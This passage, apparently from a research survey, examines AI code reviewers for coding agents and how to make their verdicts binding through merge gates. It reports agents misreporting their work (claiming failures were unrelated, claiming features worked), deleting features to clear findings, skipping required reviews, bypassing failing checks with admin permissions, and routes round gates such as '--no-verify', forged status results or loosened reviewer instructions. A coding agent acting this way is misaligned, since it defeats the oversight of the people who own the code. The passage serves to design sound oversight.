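The sample also covers only about 9% of CodeRabbit's code review comments in these projects. Developers may be more likely to reply when they object to a comment than when they fix the problem, which would make CodeRabbit look worse than it is. The data end in September 2025, and the acceptance rate had been rising by about half a percentage point a month.

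False alarms are still a problem. In roughly 43% of them, CodeRabbit had misunderstood the lines it was reviewing, and in another 43% it had misunderstood how the wider system worked. Only about 10% came from not seeing code in other files, so many of the reviewer's mistakes would remain even if it had access to the whole project.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) reported much higher figures in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, but they used a different measure, which was how often someone had marked the discussion of an AI review comment as resolved on GitHub. Across 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects, the rate was 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex.

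These figures aren't comparable with CodeRabbit's 36.4%, because they include comments that nobody answered and because a developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing the code. They also don't rank the three products fairly. Nearly 90% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functions that were missing or didn't work, while many of Copilot's concerned documentation or alternative ways of writing the code. Documentation is often quicker to correct than a fault in the program.

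An unresolved discussion is just as hard to interpret. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 that contained a reply from the developer. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but hadn't marked it as resolved. In 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberate. The reviewer's suggestion was incorrect in only 67. The researchers call resolution an imperfect measure of usefulness.

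Convenience also affects whether developers act on a comment. They acted on 75.5% of comments that included a code change they could apply directly, compared with about 65% of other comments. The ready-made changes may have addressed simpler problems, but an easy fix doesn't make a finding more likely to be true.

This matters if a company uses past reactions to filter its reviewer's comments. The CodeRabbit researchers trained a small model to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a tool could hide them. Developers had rejected 68% of the comments that the best version predicted they would reject. A filter like this would hide some useful comments by mistake, and it would also learn to hide correct findings that developers tend not to want.

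### When a reviewer is worth its cost

The engineer who built Anthropic's three-agent system found that the evaluator was more useful when the task was harder for the coding agent. With Claude Opus 4.5, the applications were at the edge of what the agent could build alone, and the evaluator caught important problems throughout the work. Opus 4.6 could handle more by itself, so the evaluator became unnecessary overhead on the parts the agent did reliably, though it still helped with the harder parts.

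The engineer therefore stopped grading each stage and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. In one run, the agents spent about four hours and $124 on a program for producing music. The program looked complete, but when the evaluator used it, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. After another round of work, the evaluator found that the recording button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

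This is one engineer's judgement from a small number of runs, without a measured comparison of the same builds with and without the evaluator. But it fits the results from Xiang and colleagues, in which review repaired many of Codex's drafts, but neither reviewer improved on the 91% pass rate Claude achieved working alone.

Each new model changes which tasks a coding agent can handle, so a team would need to repeat the comparison when it upgrades. It could run a sample of its own tasks with and without the reviewer, then count the drafts that review fixed and the ones it broke. But the team shouldn't judge the reviewer by the average result alone. If an agent builds invoice endpoints correctly almost every time but a rare failure would expose every customer's bills, a reviewer that seldom finds anything could still be worth paying for.

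## When does obeying the reviewer make the code worse?

Obeying a reviewer makes the code worse when the finding is wrong and the coding agent breaks working code to satisfy it. It can also make the code worse when the finding is right but the agent breaks something else while fixing it. Both risks matter more as first drafts improve, because there is more working code to break and less to repair. These risks are the best argument for letting a coding agent refuse a finding. They are a good reason not to force the agent to edit its code, but a much weaker reason to let it ship the code while the finding is still open.

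The evidence comes mostly from controlled experiments, some of them small. One source is a company's blog post, and another's author has a commercial interest in the result.

### Imbue's experiment

*How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes a pipeline tested on Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real projects. An implementer wrote the code, a reviewer commented on it, and a fixer acted on the comments. The agents didn't see each other's conversations, and the fixer couldn't see the benchmark's tests. Imbue ran those tests four times on every version of the code and kept the lowest score.

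Review made no statistically significant difference to the mean score. In more than 70% of trials the score didn't change, although some of the edits were useful. In one task, the fixer stopped a program from repeating its setup every time another part requested the version number. Review also raised some scores. One implementer passed 22 of 23 tests, and all four fixer configurations raised this to 23. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) also found little effect in a smaller comparison. On 44 tasks from the related SWE-bench Verified, Claude solved 33 without review and 32 with ordinary review.

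The clearest case of harm involved qutebrowser, a web browser. Claude Opus correctly fixed a fault in how the browser read colour values, and its version passed every test. The reviewer commented that the fix needed its own tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added them but also rewrote the rounding, which caused an existing test to fail. Sonnet wrongly wrote that the failure was "unrelated to our changes" and finished.

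The reviewer's request was reasonable, and adding the tests did no harm. The damage came from an edit nobody had asked for, which Imbue calls overreach. The case also weakens the argument for letting agents dismiss criticism, because Sonnet dismissed a test failure that correctly indicated a problem. A merge gate that required the test to pass would have blocked the broken version.

To look at regressions more closely, the company took 15 tasks in which the implementer had passed every test. The reviewer reported missing tests in six of them and possible errors in two. After the fixer acted on these findings, one of the eight tasks had become worse. Eight cases are too few to give a useful rate, since a standard 95% interval around one in eight runs from below 1% to about 53%.

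### Longer reviews and larger edits

The largest drop in test score that Imbue describes followed a detailed review. Opus had changed how Ansible, a tool for managing servers, works with a Linux security library, and its code passed 16 of 17 tests. The reviewer reported a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. When Sonnet received only a summary of the review, it dealt with all three by changing four lines, and the score stayed at 16. When it received the full explanation, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the score fell to 8.

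All nine tests of the new work now failed, so the eight that passed must have been the tests of existing behaviour. Opus's version had passed only seven of those, so a gate that tested only existing behaviour would have recorded an improvement.

The company then measured how many lines the fixers changed in 64 trials on 16 tasks:

| Fixer | Review | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
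| Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |
| Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |

Sonnet's average more than doubled with the full reviews, while Opus's barely changed. But if each row covers one trial per task, a single trial accounted for almost half of the lines Sonnet changed in response to full reviews.

According to Imbue, the long analysis gave Sonnet enough material to invent its own approach and get it wrong. A controlled experiment with other models also found that extra material can do harm. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had a model revise 357 short Python programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 under the ordinary prompt and 100 when the prompt also included material written by another model.

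Imbue addressed this by changing one sentence in the fixer's instructions. Instead of "Fix the issues identified", the new versions told the fixer to act only when it was confident, or to skip anything it couldn't fix safely. Each new version reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its catastrophic regressions, while Opus behaved much as before. The post doesn't report how many valid findings Sonnet skipped as a result. It recommends that people review whatever the fixer skips, so that the fixer can't dismiss a finding by skipping it.

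### The break-even rule

Whether review improves the average result depends on how good the drafts were to begin with. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right before review, *f* the share of wrong drafts that review fixes, and *b* the share of right drafts that it breaks. Wrong drafts make up 1 − *a* of the total, so repairs add (1 − *a*)*f* to the pass rate. Right drafts make up *a* of the total, so breakages subtract *ab*:

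net gain = (1 − a)f − ab

This is simple bookkeeping, and it holds exactly for any set of drafts that someone has tested before and after review. The results from Xiang and colleagues, whose reviewer returned a complete program after reading another model's draft, show how the sign can change:

| Writer and reviewer | Right before review (a) | Wrong drafts fixed (f) | Right drafts broken (b) | Net gain |
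|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex, reviewed by Claude | 83 of 116 (71.6%) | 26 of 33 (78.8%) | 5 of 83 (6.0%) | +18.1 points |
| Claude, reviewed by Codex | 106 of 116 (91.4%) | 3 of 10 (30.0%) | 13 of 106 (12.3%) | −8.6 points |

For the first row, the calculation is 0.284 × 0.788 − 0.716 × 0.060, or about 0.181. In the second, Codex broke 13 working drafts and Claude had written only ten failing ones, so there would have been fewer working drafts after Codex's changes even if it had repaired all ten.

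Review leaves the pass rate unchanged when *f* = *b* × *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of drafts that are right, *b* is the share of right drafts the reviewer breaks, and *f* is the share of wrong drafts it fixes. Reitich points out that the multiplier *a*/(1 − *a*) rises steeply, from 3 when 75% of drafts are right to 19 when 95% are. To offset breaking 6% of right drafts, a reviewer would have to fix 18% of wrong ones at 75% accuracy and 114% at 95%, which is impossible. Review can therefore start to lower the pass rate when a team upgrades its coding agent but not its reviewer.

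The calculation can't predict exactly when that will happen, because *f* and *b* also depend on who wrote the drafts. Claude broke 6% of Codex's working drafts but only 3% of its own. The 30% repair rate for Codex is based on ten drafts. Reitich found that both rates changed in an arithmetic experiment with two older models. When Llama 3.2 received worked solutions from Mistral, it corrected 32 wrong answers and made 114 right ones wrong. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 and made 10 wrong.

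The rule covers a pipeline that sends every draft through review and accepts whatever comes back. A pipeline can do better by first deciding whether a draft needs editing. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to set a threshold for editing answers to financial questions. Its system predicts how much of an answer is wrong and edits the answer only if that share is at least *b*/(*f* + *b*).

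In Guo and colleagues' tests, an ordinary instruction to check and revise recovered 8.1% of the missing content and damaged 6.7% of the correct content. By the break-even rule, such a revision is worthwhile only if at least about 45% of the answer is wrong. The new system recovered 14.6% and damaged 2.1%. The threshold contributed to this gain, but Guo and colleagues credit most of it to pointing the model to the doubtful passage and limiting what it could change. The tests covered finance rather than code and used small models, but the remedy, like Imbue's, gives the fixer less freedom to change things that already work.

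### Giving in to false alarms

A pipeline that often doesn't act on its reviewer's advice gains some protection when that advice is wrong. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics study, the pipeline left its answer unchanged after two thirds of correct warnings, but it also kept 92% of the correct answers that the reviewer wrongly flagged. The group of three peers, which acted on nearly every correct warning, kept 71%. The researchers attribute both of the pipeline's results to the same feature, which made any critique easier to set aside.

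The peers' policy was still the better one in the main experiment, and a rough calculation shows why. Of every 100 warnings among the peers, about 64 were correct and led to 18 repairs, while 36 were false and led the group to change about 10 correct answers. In the pipeline, 86 were correct and led to 4 repairs, and 14 were false and changed about 1 correct answer. The peers came out ahead by about 8 answers per 100 warnings, and the pipeline by about 3. (The published rates may not cover exactly the same cases.)

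When Yang and colleagues let the pipeline revise more often before each submission, their measure of harm from misleading reviews rose from 8.3% to 18.3%.

Coding agents also make changes when nothing is wrong. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) asked three Claude models to review five correct pull requests five times each and fix any problems. The smallest model edited the code in 16 of its 25 runs. The other two changed it every time, and the largest deleted the new feature in five runs. When GitHub Copilot reviewed the same pull requests, the two smaller models edited the code in 12 of 15 runs each. Wynter doesn't report how many of the other edits broke anything. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) points out that somebody has to review and maintain even a harmless edit, and that reviewers work less effectively as changes get larger.

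False accusations can do more direct damage. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tasks in which the agent's finished work was correct but a later message blamed it for a fault. The agent had records that supported its work but couldn't check the facts that would settle the dispute. In one task, a manager blamed a web certificate setting for a mismatch. The agent recognised that deleting the setting would disable secure connections to the site, and deleted it anyway. The worst-performing model damaged correct work in 60% of its runs, and stronger models often did so after finding the evidence that supported the work.

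Every accusation in that test was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would have done no damage. Bui (2026) also tested valid criticism in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*. In two sets of patch reviews, five Gemini models gave in to mistaken complaints 7% to 28% of the time. Prompting agents to be stubborn reduced these reversals, but only by making them reject valid hints too.

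A better method was to have the agent record what it had checked, and how sure it was, before it read the complaint. This cut mistaken reversals in patch review to almost zero, while writing the same record after reading the complaint helped very little. If the agent was confident and the complaint was vague, it kept its work and asked which case had failed. Mao and colleagues also treat keeping the work and asking for the missing evidence as the right response. Neither policy justifies shipping disputed code before getting an answer.

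### Correct findings that lead to bad repairs

A fixer can also satisfy a correct finding in a way that defeats its purpose. Wynter planted faults in 25 pull requests, most of them breaches of a project's own rules, and gave the models findings from an automated checker. Sometimes the models cleared a finding by deleting the new feature that contained the fault. The mid-sized model did this in 29 of 125 runs when the checker's test for deleted files was turned off, and in 2 when it was on.

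In the invoice example, removing the endpoint would stop customers from reading one another's bills, and a reviewer that looked only for the leak would approve the change. But the company would still have no way to deliver invoices as files.

An incomplete finding led the smallest model to defer too much. One planted fault broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one. In four of five runs, the model treated that report as complete and fixed only that call. Without the checker, it had repaired the whole fault every time.

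Even so, the same experiment is strong evidence against ignoring findings in general. The share of runs that produced a working repair rose from 26% to 69% for the smallest model, from 46% to 90% for the mid-sized one and from 45% to 93% for the largest. The checker, which Wynter's company sells, detected all 31 planted faults, so the gains may be smaller with a reviewer that misses faults or raises more false alarms.

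### Why a veto costs less than a rewrite

Most of the harm in these experiments happened when an agent changed the code. In Imbue's pipeline, a fixer edited it in response to a review. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the reviewer replaced it. These results are evidence against forced changes and rewrite authority, but they say little against a veto, which leaves the code as it is:

| Arrangement | If the finding is right | If the finding is wrong |
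|---|---|---|
| The coding agent may refuse and ship | The fault can reach users | Working code ships on time |
| A fixer must change the code | The fault goes away if the repair works | Working code may break |
| The reviewer rewrites the code | The fault goes away if the rewrite works | Working code may break, perhaps without another check |
| The reviewer has a veto | The fault stays out until someone repairs it | Working code ships late |

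If Codex had been able to block Claude's drafts but not replace them, the 13 working drafts that it broke would have been delayed but still correct, and anyone who ran the tests could have released them. Codex might also have blocked working drafts that it did not break in the real experiment, so there could have been more than 13 delays. But someone could have ended those delays by lifting the block, whereas the programs Codex broke would stay broken until someone noticed.

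A veto loses this advantage if editing the code is the only way to clear it, because a coding agent faced with a mistaken finding will eventually change something just to get past it. The agent therefore needs a way to dispute the finding with evidence while leaving the code unchanged, but it shouldn't be able to treat its own objection as permission to proceed.

### When is a change worth holding?

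A veto has a price, so a pipeline shouldn't hold a change for every finding. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is right, *L* the loss if the faulty code ships, and *D* the cost of delaying good code. Holding the change makes sense when

p × L > (1 − p) × D

The left side is the expected loss that the hold prevents, and the right side is the expected loss from holding good code. The break-even probability is *D*/(*L* + *D*). If a correct finding also causes a harmful delay, *L* should be the loss prevented minus the loss from the delay.

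To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that leaking customers' invoices would cost the company $200,000 and holding the endpoint for a day would cost $1,000. Even if the finding has only a 5% chance of being right, the hold prevents an expected loss of $10,000 at an expected cost of $950. Shipping is the better choice only if the coding agent is more than about 99.5% sure that the reviewer is wrong. Sonnet's mistake about the failing colour test shows why an agent's own confidence is a poor basis for that decision.

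Now suppose the reviewer reports that the downloaded file's name is misspelled, a mistake that would cost $50 if it shipped. Even if the reviewer is 95% certain, the expected loss is $47.50, and the expected cost of a needless delay is $50. The company should ship the endpoint and correct the spelling later. A severity label is useful in this calculation if it reflects the likely loss and not just the reviewer's confidence.

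A reviewer can use a similar calculation to decide whether to raise a finding at all. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI trained for its Codex models. They want the expected benefit of a correct finding to outweigh the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. They accepted that the reviewer would miss some real faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy.

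Their figures also give a rough idea of *p*. When the reviewer commented on pull requests written entirely by Codex, 46% of the comments led the author to change the code. Authors can ignore correct comments or act on wrong ones, so this doesn't measure accuracy. But if 46% of findings were right, a hold would be worthwhile whenever the possible loss was more than about 1.2 times the loss from delay. Most serious security faults would easily meet that threshold, but many comments about style would not.

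Delay can do serious harm. In Meiklejohn's case, the app had to work while the band was still on stage, so a repair the next morning would have been too late. An urgent security patch is a harder case still, because holding it leaves an existing fault open to attack. In such cases *D* may be as large as *L*, and then holding the change is better only if the finding is more likely right than wrong. A quick test that settles whether the finding is right can then be better than either shipping or waiting based on a guess about *p*.

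## How can a verdict be made binding?

A verdict is binding only if the agent under review cannot lift it. The coding agent may fix the code or dispute the finding, but a person or system it doesn't control must decide when to lift the block. An orchestrator whose job is to get the task finished shouldn't make that decision either.

Most of the evidence is product documentation, which describes what a tool can enforce but not whether enforcement improves the code. The rest is practitioners' accounts of their own systems. None of these sources compares the same pipeline with and without a binding verdict.

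### Four patterns, from weakest to strongest

The weakest pattern is an instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "Don't open a pull request until the reviewer has passed the code". It takes seconds to write, but the agent decides whether to follow it. In the Superpowers report, the orchestrator skipped reviews on all eight tasks, even though its written procedure called for them.

When a reply is required, the coding agent has to answer every finding, or tick a box for every requirement, before it moves on. This is stronger mainly because it leaves a record that a person can check later. However, an agent can write the replies without changing any code, and forced acknowledgement lowered uptake in Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

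A blocking script relies less on the agent's cooperation. It is a small program that runs at a fixed point, such as when the agent tries to save a set of changes as a *commit*, and blocks the commit if a check fails. But the script usually runs on the same machine as the agent, so the agent may be able to edit it or switch it off. Git, the program most projects use to record changes, has a `--no-verify` option that skips the scripts that run before a commit.

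The strongest pattern is a merge gate that the agent can't change. It runs on the service that holds the official code, under settings that only an administrator can edit. An agent that skipped every check on its own machine still couldn't merge.

*Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a required reply that failed and a blocking script that worked. Meiklejohn's pull request template asked the author to tick a box confirming that they had attached a screenshot of the change working. The agent ignored it, and when he rewrote the template "more aggressively", the agent ignored it "more creatively".

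He enforced a different rule with a script. His live-music app has a dark mode that works only if every part of the screen uses named colours, which all switch together. The agent kept writing fixed colour codes, which broke dark mode for whole pages. The script now scans each commit and blocks any that contains a fixed colour code.

The rules differ, so this isn't a fair test of the two patterns. A program can easily recognise a fixed colour code, but it can't easily determine whether a screenshot shows a working feature. Some requirements stay as templates and instructions because nobody knows how to write a script that checks them.

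The scan was one of 52 guardrails that Meiklejohn added in two weeks, each in response to something the agent had just done. He had to write one of them, a block on editing branches that had already merged, four times. His log of notable failures lists 22 incidents from the first of those weeks and 34 from the second. In 11 of the first week's incidents and 16 of the second's, the agent had claimed that something worked when it didn't.

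Meiklejohn found that each guardrail worked for the fault it targeted, and the log doesn't record how many faults the guardrails stopped or how much work the agent did each week, so these figures don't show that the guardrails were useless. The figures do suggest that scripts catch only the failures someone has already described. In one redesign, the tests reported 543 passes and no failures, but the live page had a black rectangle for a banner and cards that didn't respond to clicks. A gate that required those tests to pass would have let the redesign through.

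### What a gate has to check

Suppose the company with the invoice endpoint wants its reviewer's verdict to be binding. Its merge gate could follow these rules:

```
when a new commit arrives:
    cancel every earlier approval
    ask the reviewer to review this commit

when anyone tries to merge:
    result = the review of the latest commit,
             posted from the reviewer's own account
    if result is missing, late, failed or unreadable:
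        block
    if result.verdict is not "pass",
       and no authorised person has lifted it:
        block
    merge that exact commit

the coding agent's account may not:
    post or dismiss reviews
    change the gate or the reviewer's instructions
    merge without passing the gate
```

The gate is an ordinary program, so it needs a verdict in a fixed format. It can't reliably interpret a review that ends "I have some concerns about access control." Anthropic's Code Review product never blocks a merge by itself, but it puts the severity counts on a line that a program can read. A team's gate could block the merge whenever the count of important findings is above zero.

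Such a gate would have to account for missing results. When a review crashes or times out, it posts no findings, and a script that treated a missing count as zero problems would let the code through. The same could happen when an organisation reaches its monthly spending cap, because the product then skips the review and posts a comment explaining why. Failed reviews don't restart automatically, so the gate should block until someone requests another.

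GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes two rules that treat a missing result as a failure. One blocks a merge while a required security scan is still running, or if nobody has set up the scanner. The other applies to GitHub Code Quality, which checks maintainability and reliability, and blocks a merge if the analysis fails for any reason, including an exhausted budget. A reviewer's gate that worked this way would also prevent merges like the one Claude Code made before any checks had registered.

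The verdict must also name the commit it covers. Otherwise the coding agent could get one version approved, add more changes and merge them all. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from an open-source security group, warns that bugs or deliberate attacks could enter the main branch this way. The gate's last step merges the exact commit it has just checked, in case another has arrived since.

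GitHub can cancel approvals automatically when new commits change the code under review, but a project has to turn this setting on. For required checks, GitHub's default is that a branch must be up to date with the main branch before the checks count, because a change that works alone may fail once someone else's work has merged.

Cancelling approvals means paying for more reviews. Cloudflare reviews the average merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) 2.7 times at an average of $1.19 per review, or about $3.20 in total. Anthropic says its reviews take 20 minutes on average and cost $15 to $25 each, so reviewing every new commit could become expensive. A team can reduce the cost by having the coding agent finish a batch of repairs before pushing them.

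GitHub also offers a less demanding rule, under which older approvals remain valid but someone other than the last person to push must approve the final version. GitHub considers it safer to cancel old approvals if maintainers are worried that someone might add unapproved code to an approved pull request.

### Keeping the coding agent away from the controls

The last part of the gate is the easiest to get wrong, because a coding agent needs some access to do its job. On GitHub, any person or program with write access can set the result of any status check, so an agent with that access could report that the reviewer had passed its code. A project can prevent this by naming one app as the only accepted source of the result. GitHub then blocks the merge if the result comes from anywhere else.

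The agent's account also needs to be off the list of accounts allowed to bypass the rules. GitHub lets administrators add roles, teams and apps to that list. When Meiklejohn's agent used an administrator option to get past failing checks, the checks had worked, but the agent had permission to bypass them.

A less obvious way for a coding agent to influence the verdict is to change the reviewer's instructions. According to GitHub, Copilot reads a project's review instructions from the branch under review, not the main branch. This lets developers try out new instructions before merging them, but it also means that a coding agent could loosen the instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is about to review. For example, it could add a line stating that the server handles permissions elsewhere and that reviewers should ignore them.

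GitHub doesn't report any case of this, and an agent might write such a line because it believed it. A project can guard against both by requiring a named team to approve any change to the instruction files. Anthropic's reviewer also takes instructions from a file in the repository, which can redefine how serious a finding has to be to count as important. Anthropic even suggests that a project might tell the reviewer to skip machine-written branches. That file and the tests the gate relies on need the same protection.

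The code under review can also be a risk. To test a change, the project has to run it in automated workflows, which may hold passwords or permission to edit the repository. By default, Copilot's coding agent can't start these workflows until a person approves. GitHub warns that removing this step may let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or read the project's secrets. An agent's faulty code could then alter the gate even though the agent's own account couldn't.

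GitHub's restrictions on its coding agent otherwise follow the principle closely. According to GitHub, the agent can push only to its own branch or to the branch of a pull request where someone has mentioned it, and it is subject to the project's protections and required checks. It can't approve or merge a pull request. When Copilot finishes a task and asks the developer who directed it for a review, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve the pull request.

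### Can Copilot block a merge?

GitHub treats approving a merge and blocking it as separate powers. If a repository requires one approval, any authorised reviewer can supply it. A reviewer who chooses "Request changes" blocks the merge, even if other people have approved, until that reviewer approves or someone dismisses the review.

Copilot originally had neither power. GitHub stated in earlier instructions that Copilot's reviews didn't count towards required approvals and wouldn't block a merge. The September 2026 change allowed its approvals to count, as a public preview. The feature is off by default, and administrators can control it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository. They can also limit it to certain files, so a company could let Copilot approve changes to its documentation but not to its invoicing code. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they do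 a person's.

Every Copilot review now includes an "approval assessment", Copilot's judgement of whether the change is ready. The assessment doesn't count towards merging unless an administrator has enabled approvals.

Copilot doesn't appear to have the second power. According to GitHub, it leaves a "Comment" review by default, and a project can configure it to leave an "Approve" review. The instructions describe no way to make it leave a "Request changes" review.

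This matters if Copilot reviews the invoice endpoint in a repository that requires one approval. If Copilot finds the leak and withholds its approval, a colleague who hasn't noticed the problem can still approve the change. If Copilot misses the leak, its own approval may be enough to satisfy the rule. The September change therefore gives Copilot more power to let code through than to block it.

Since August 2026, GitHub (2026) has offered full Copilot reviews of pull requests from Copilot's own coding agent. It is unclear from the approval announcement whether Copilot's approval counts for these pull requests. If it does, a developer could ask Copilot for a change, receive Copilot's approval and merge the change without a second person having to review it.

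A team can make Copilot's comments block a merge by requiring someone to resolve every comment first, which is a form of required reply. The person who resolves a Copilot comment can now label it "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect", and GitHub uses the label to improve the product. Any of these labels closes the comment, so the rule's effectiveness depends on the limits on who can resolve comments.

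Code Quality can block merges more firmly. An administrator chooses a severity level, and GitHub then blocks the merge until someone has fixed or dismissed every finding at or above that level. The findings come from fixed rules rather than Copilot's judgement, so they wouldn't cover everything in a Copilot review.

Dismissal is also the weak point of a human reviewer's objection. *Main Branch*, a newsletter about GitHub, wrote that a required review is "only as strong as its dismiss button". If the reviewer who requested changes isn't available, anyone with write access can normally dismiss the review, and a coding agent may have write access. GitHub's July notice, *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026), announced a setting that addresses this problem by limiting dismissal to named users, teams and apps.

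GitHub (2017) had already added this protection to an older feature for protecting branches, at least for repositories owned by organisations. The 2026 change brought it to rulesets, which GitHub now recommends. Projects still have to enable it, and it won't help if the coding agent uses the account of someone on the list.

### How Cloudflare blocks merges

Cloudflare gives its AI reviewers the power to object. Its coordinating agent turns the specialists' findings into a single decision. A finding is critical if the fault would cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it. A warning marks a measurable step backwards or a concrete risk, and a suggestion is an optional improvement. The coordinator then follows a fixed table:

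| What the coordinator concludes | What happens to the merge request |
|---|---|
| No problems, or only suggestions | The system approves it |
| Some warnings, but no risk to the live service | The system approves it with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | The system withdraws any approval it gave earlier |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to the live service | The system requests changes and blocks the merge |

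The leak in the invoice endpoint would count as critical, since any customer could exploit it. But it would be blocked only if a reviewer found it, and Cloudflare doesn't run every specialist on every change. The full set reviews changes that are longer than 100 lines or touch files whose names suggest a connection with security. Other changes get fewer reviewers, so a 60-line endpoint in a file called "invoices" might go through without the security specialist. A team that copies this arrangement should decide which parts of its product always need a full review, instead of relying on file names.

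Cloudflare also lets human reviewers override the block. If one comments "break glass", the system approves the merge request regardless of what the AI reviewers found. Engineers can then ship an urgent fix, or keep working when the review system has a bug or the AI provider is down. The system records each override.

In the first month, engineers used the override command 288 times across 48,095 merge requests, or 0.6%. This figure, which Cloudflare is proud of, doesn't show how often engineers overrode a block, because Cloudflare doesn't report how many merge requests the system blocked. Most may never have been blocked, and an engineer might have used the command before the review started.

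Its table of findings lists 7,425 critical findings. One merge request can have several, so critical findings blocked at most 7,425 merge requests. If every use of "break glass" released one of those merge requests, engineers overrode at least about 4% of the blocks. The real rate could be much higher or lower, because some uses may have had nothing to do with a critical finding.

The command also has to come from a person. Cloudflare says a human reviewer writes it but doesn't explain how the system checks this. A coding agent that posts comments through its developer's account could look like a human reviewer, so a pipeline with such agents would need to limit the command to accounts that no agent can use.

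The rule that closes a finding when someone replies "acknowledged" or "won't fix" would also have to change, because it would let a coding agent close findings against its own code. Cloudflare's rule for developers who reply "I disagree" is better. The coordinator reads the justification, then either closes the finding or argues back, so the author of the code can challenge a finding but another agent decides whether the challenge succeeds.

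### Agreeing on "done" before coding

A binding verdict is fairer and harder to dispute if both agents know in advance what the reviewer will test. Anthropic tried this in the three-agent system that built a program for making video games. The planner's specification was deliberately general, so before each stage the generator proposed what it would build and how to check that it worked. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed, before the generator wrote any code.

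The agreement for the third stage, which covered the game's level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator checked them by using the running program and filed a bug wherever the program's behaviour differed from the agreement. The engineer found the bug reports specific enough for the generator to act on without further investigation.

For the invoice endpoint, one criterion could be that a customer who asks for another customer's invoice gets an error. The coding agent couldn't later claim that the login check was enough, because it would have agreed to a test that the login check alone doesn't pass. The reviewer also couldn't add new demands each round and describe them as part of the original task.

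The evaluator's hard thresholds applied separately to product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Suppose an application scores 9 out of 10 on three of these criteria and 3 on functionality. Its average is 7.5, which might pass if only the average counted. With a separate threshold of 6 for each criterion, it fails, so an attractive screen can't make up for a feature that doesn't work. (These numbers are invented.)

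The arrangement has two weaknesses. The generator could propose easy tests for its own work, and a lenient evaluator, as Anthropic's was at first, might accept them. A person could reduce this risk by reading the agreement, which is usually shorter than the code. The agents also communicated through files that both could edit. Anthropic doesn't report any tampering, but a team that wants the agreement to bind the coding agent should store the final version where that agent can't change it.

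The evidence for these agreements comes from runs by one engineer, who didn't test the agreements separately from the rest of the system. After a more capable model came out, the engineer removed the stages and presumably the agreements with them. Agreed criteria may therefore be most useful when the specification is vague or the task is difficult for the coding agent.

### Which findings should block a merge?

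A gate enforces the reviewer's mistakes along with its correct findings, and wrong findings can delay good code or lead an agent to break it. The risk is real, but it's a reason to limit what blocks automatically, not to let the coding agent decide. A team can match the strength of the response to the kind of finding:

| Kind of finding | Example for the invoice endpoint | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
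| Failure that anyone can reproduce | A test logs in as one customer and downloads another's invoice | Blocks until the test passes |
| Breach of a precise rule | The endpoint has no entry in the company's API documentation | Blocks until someone fixes it or an authorised person grants an exception |
| Serious concern that depends on judgement | The reviewer suspects that an older download page skips the permission check but can't run it | Holds the change and sends the question to a person |
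| Minor concern that depends on judgement | The reviewer thinks a function has a confusing name | Posts a comment and allows the merge |

Reproducible failures are the safest to enforce because the block doesn't rest on the reviewer's opinion. If the reviewer is wrong about the leak, the test passes and there is nothing to block. Qodex, a company that sells AI code review, similarly limits what can stop a merge. Blocking is off by default, and when a team turns it on, only findings that the product has verified can block.

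That policy may be too weak for serious suspicions. A reviewer may be unable to reproduce a fault because it lacks access to a database or because the fault appears only under heavy use. If the possible loss is large enough, even an unlikely fault can justify holding the change while someone checks. The finding shouldn't block the work indefinitely, but it should get more attention than an ordinary review comment.

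A test can also be wrong. Suppose the company allows accountants to download their clients' invoices, but the reviewer writes a test that expects an error for everyone except the customer. Correct code will always fail this test. The coding agent should be able to point this out and ask for a decision without editing the test or the code. Automatic blocks therefore need an override too, controlled by someone other than the coding agent.

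Precise rules fall between a failing test and a judgement. In *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, Reimann describes how the company introduces them gradually. Its more than 60 engineering standards documents use "should" for recommendations and "must" for requirements. Once the owner of a subject approves a document, the AI reviewer can report breaches, but only as advice. After Cloudflare promotes the document to "enforced", the reviewer responds to a breach of a "must" by withholding approval or blocking the merge, depending on the severity.

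In about four months, the reviewer reported close to 230,000 breaches and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them (7%). Reimann's introduction describes these as 16,000 blocked merges, but withholding approval doesn't always block a merge. Reimann doesn't report how many of the findings were correct. The trial period is still useful because it lets a team see how often people dispute a rule before the rule starts blocking their work. Reimann gives different reasons for it: teams need time to absorb new requirements, and some rules need more work before Cloudflare can enforce them.

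Cloudflare has started to offer a *linter*, a tool that scans code for known patterns, alongside the AI reviewer. It is meant for language-specific rules that a program can check exactly. A linter takes milliseconds, while the AI review takes a few minutes. It also applies a rule the same way every time, which makes it better suited to an automatic block. Meiklejohn's scan for fixed colour codes is a simple example of such a check.

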